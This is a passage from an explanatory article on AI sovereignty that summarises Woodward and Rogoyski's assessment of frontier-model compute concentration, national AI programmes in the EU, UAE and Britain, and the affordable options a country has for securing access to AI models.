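Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on its way to building frontier models independently. They cite CNAS's estimate that the two control about 90% of the compute used for such models. Epoch AI, which counts AI chips more broadly, puts their share at 82%. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so even a country that could afford one such model would soon need several times as much money for the next.

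The largest national programmes still depend on American technology. The European Union wants four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Europe would have to import those chips, and the sites would together hold at most about 500,000, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it obtained American chips by accepting US conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

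European researchers disagree about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't think Europe can compete with Mythos or Fable. He wants Europe to secure access by contract, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's proposal makes more sense given the costs. But a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable running in June, because the company was obeying the US government, so Europe would need that government to promise access.

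Woodward and Rogoyski list what a country without a frontier developer could afford:

| What a country can build | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own machines to run open-weight or licensed models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
| Legal control over its data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
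| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million a model | Neglect by foreign companies |
| Its own testers and engineers | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what it obtains |

A determined country can build last year's frontier model, or one like it, because better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result. Much defensive cybersecurity work, such as sorting through system logs and deciding which flaws to repair first, doesn't need anything newer. But last year's model may not be enough against an attacker with this year's. Woodward and Rogoyski add that for a country short of money, basic measures such as repairing known flaws and protecting passwords would almost certainly improve security more than training a model.

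Britain has roughly followed this plan, but it still lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else. Its public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in a year, and it has one of the best government bodies for testing models. A group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

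Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. They want allied governments to negotiate published criteria for any future restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for friendly countries. A country that relies on stored weights would also need to negotiate over chips, since most chips that run such models are designed in the US and Washington can restrict those too.
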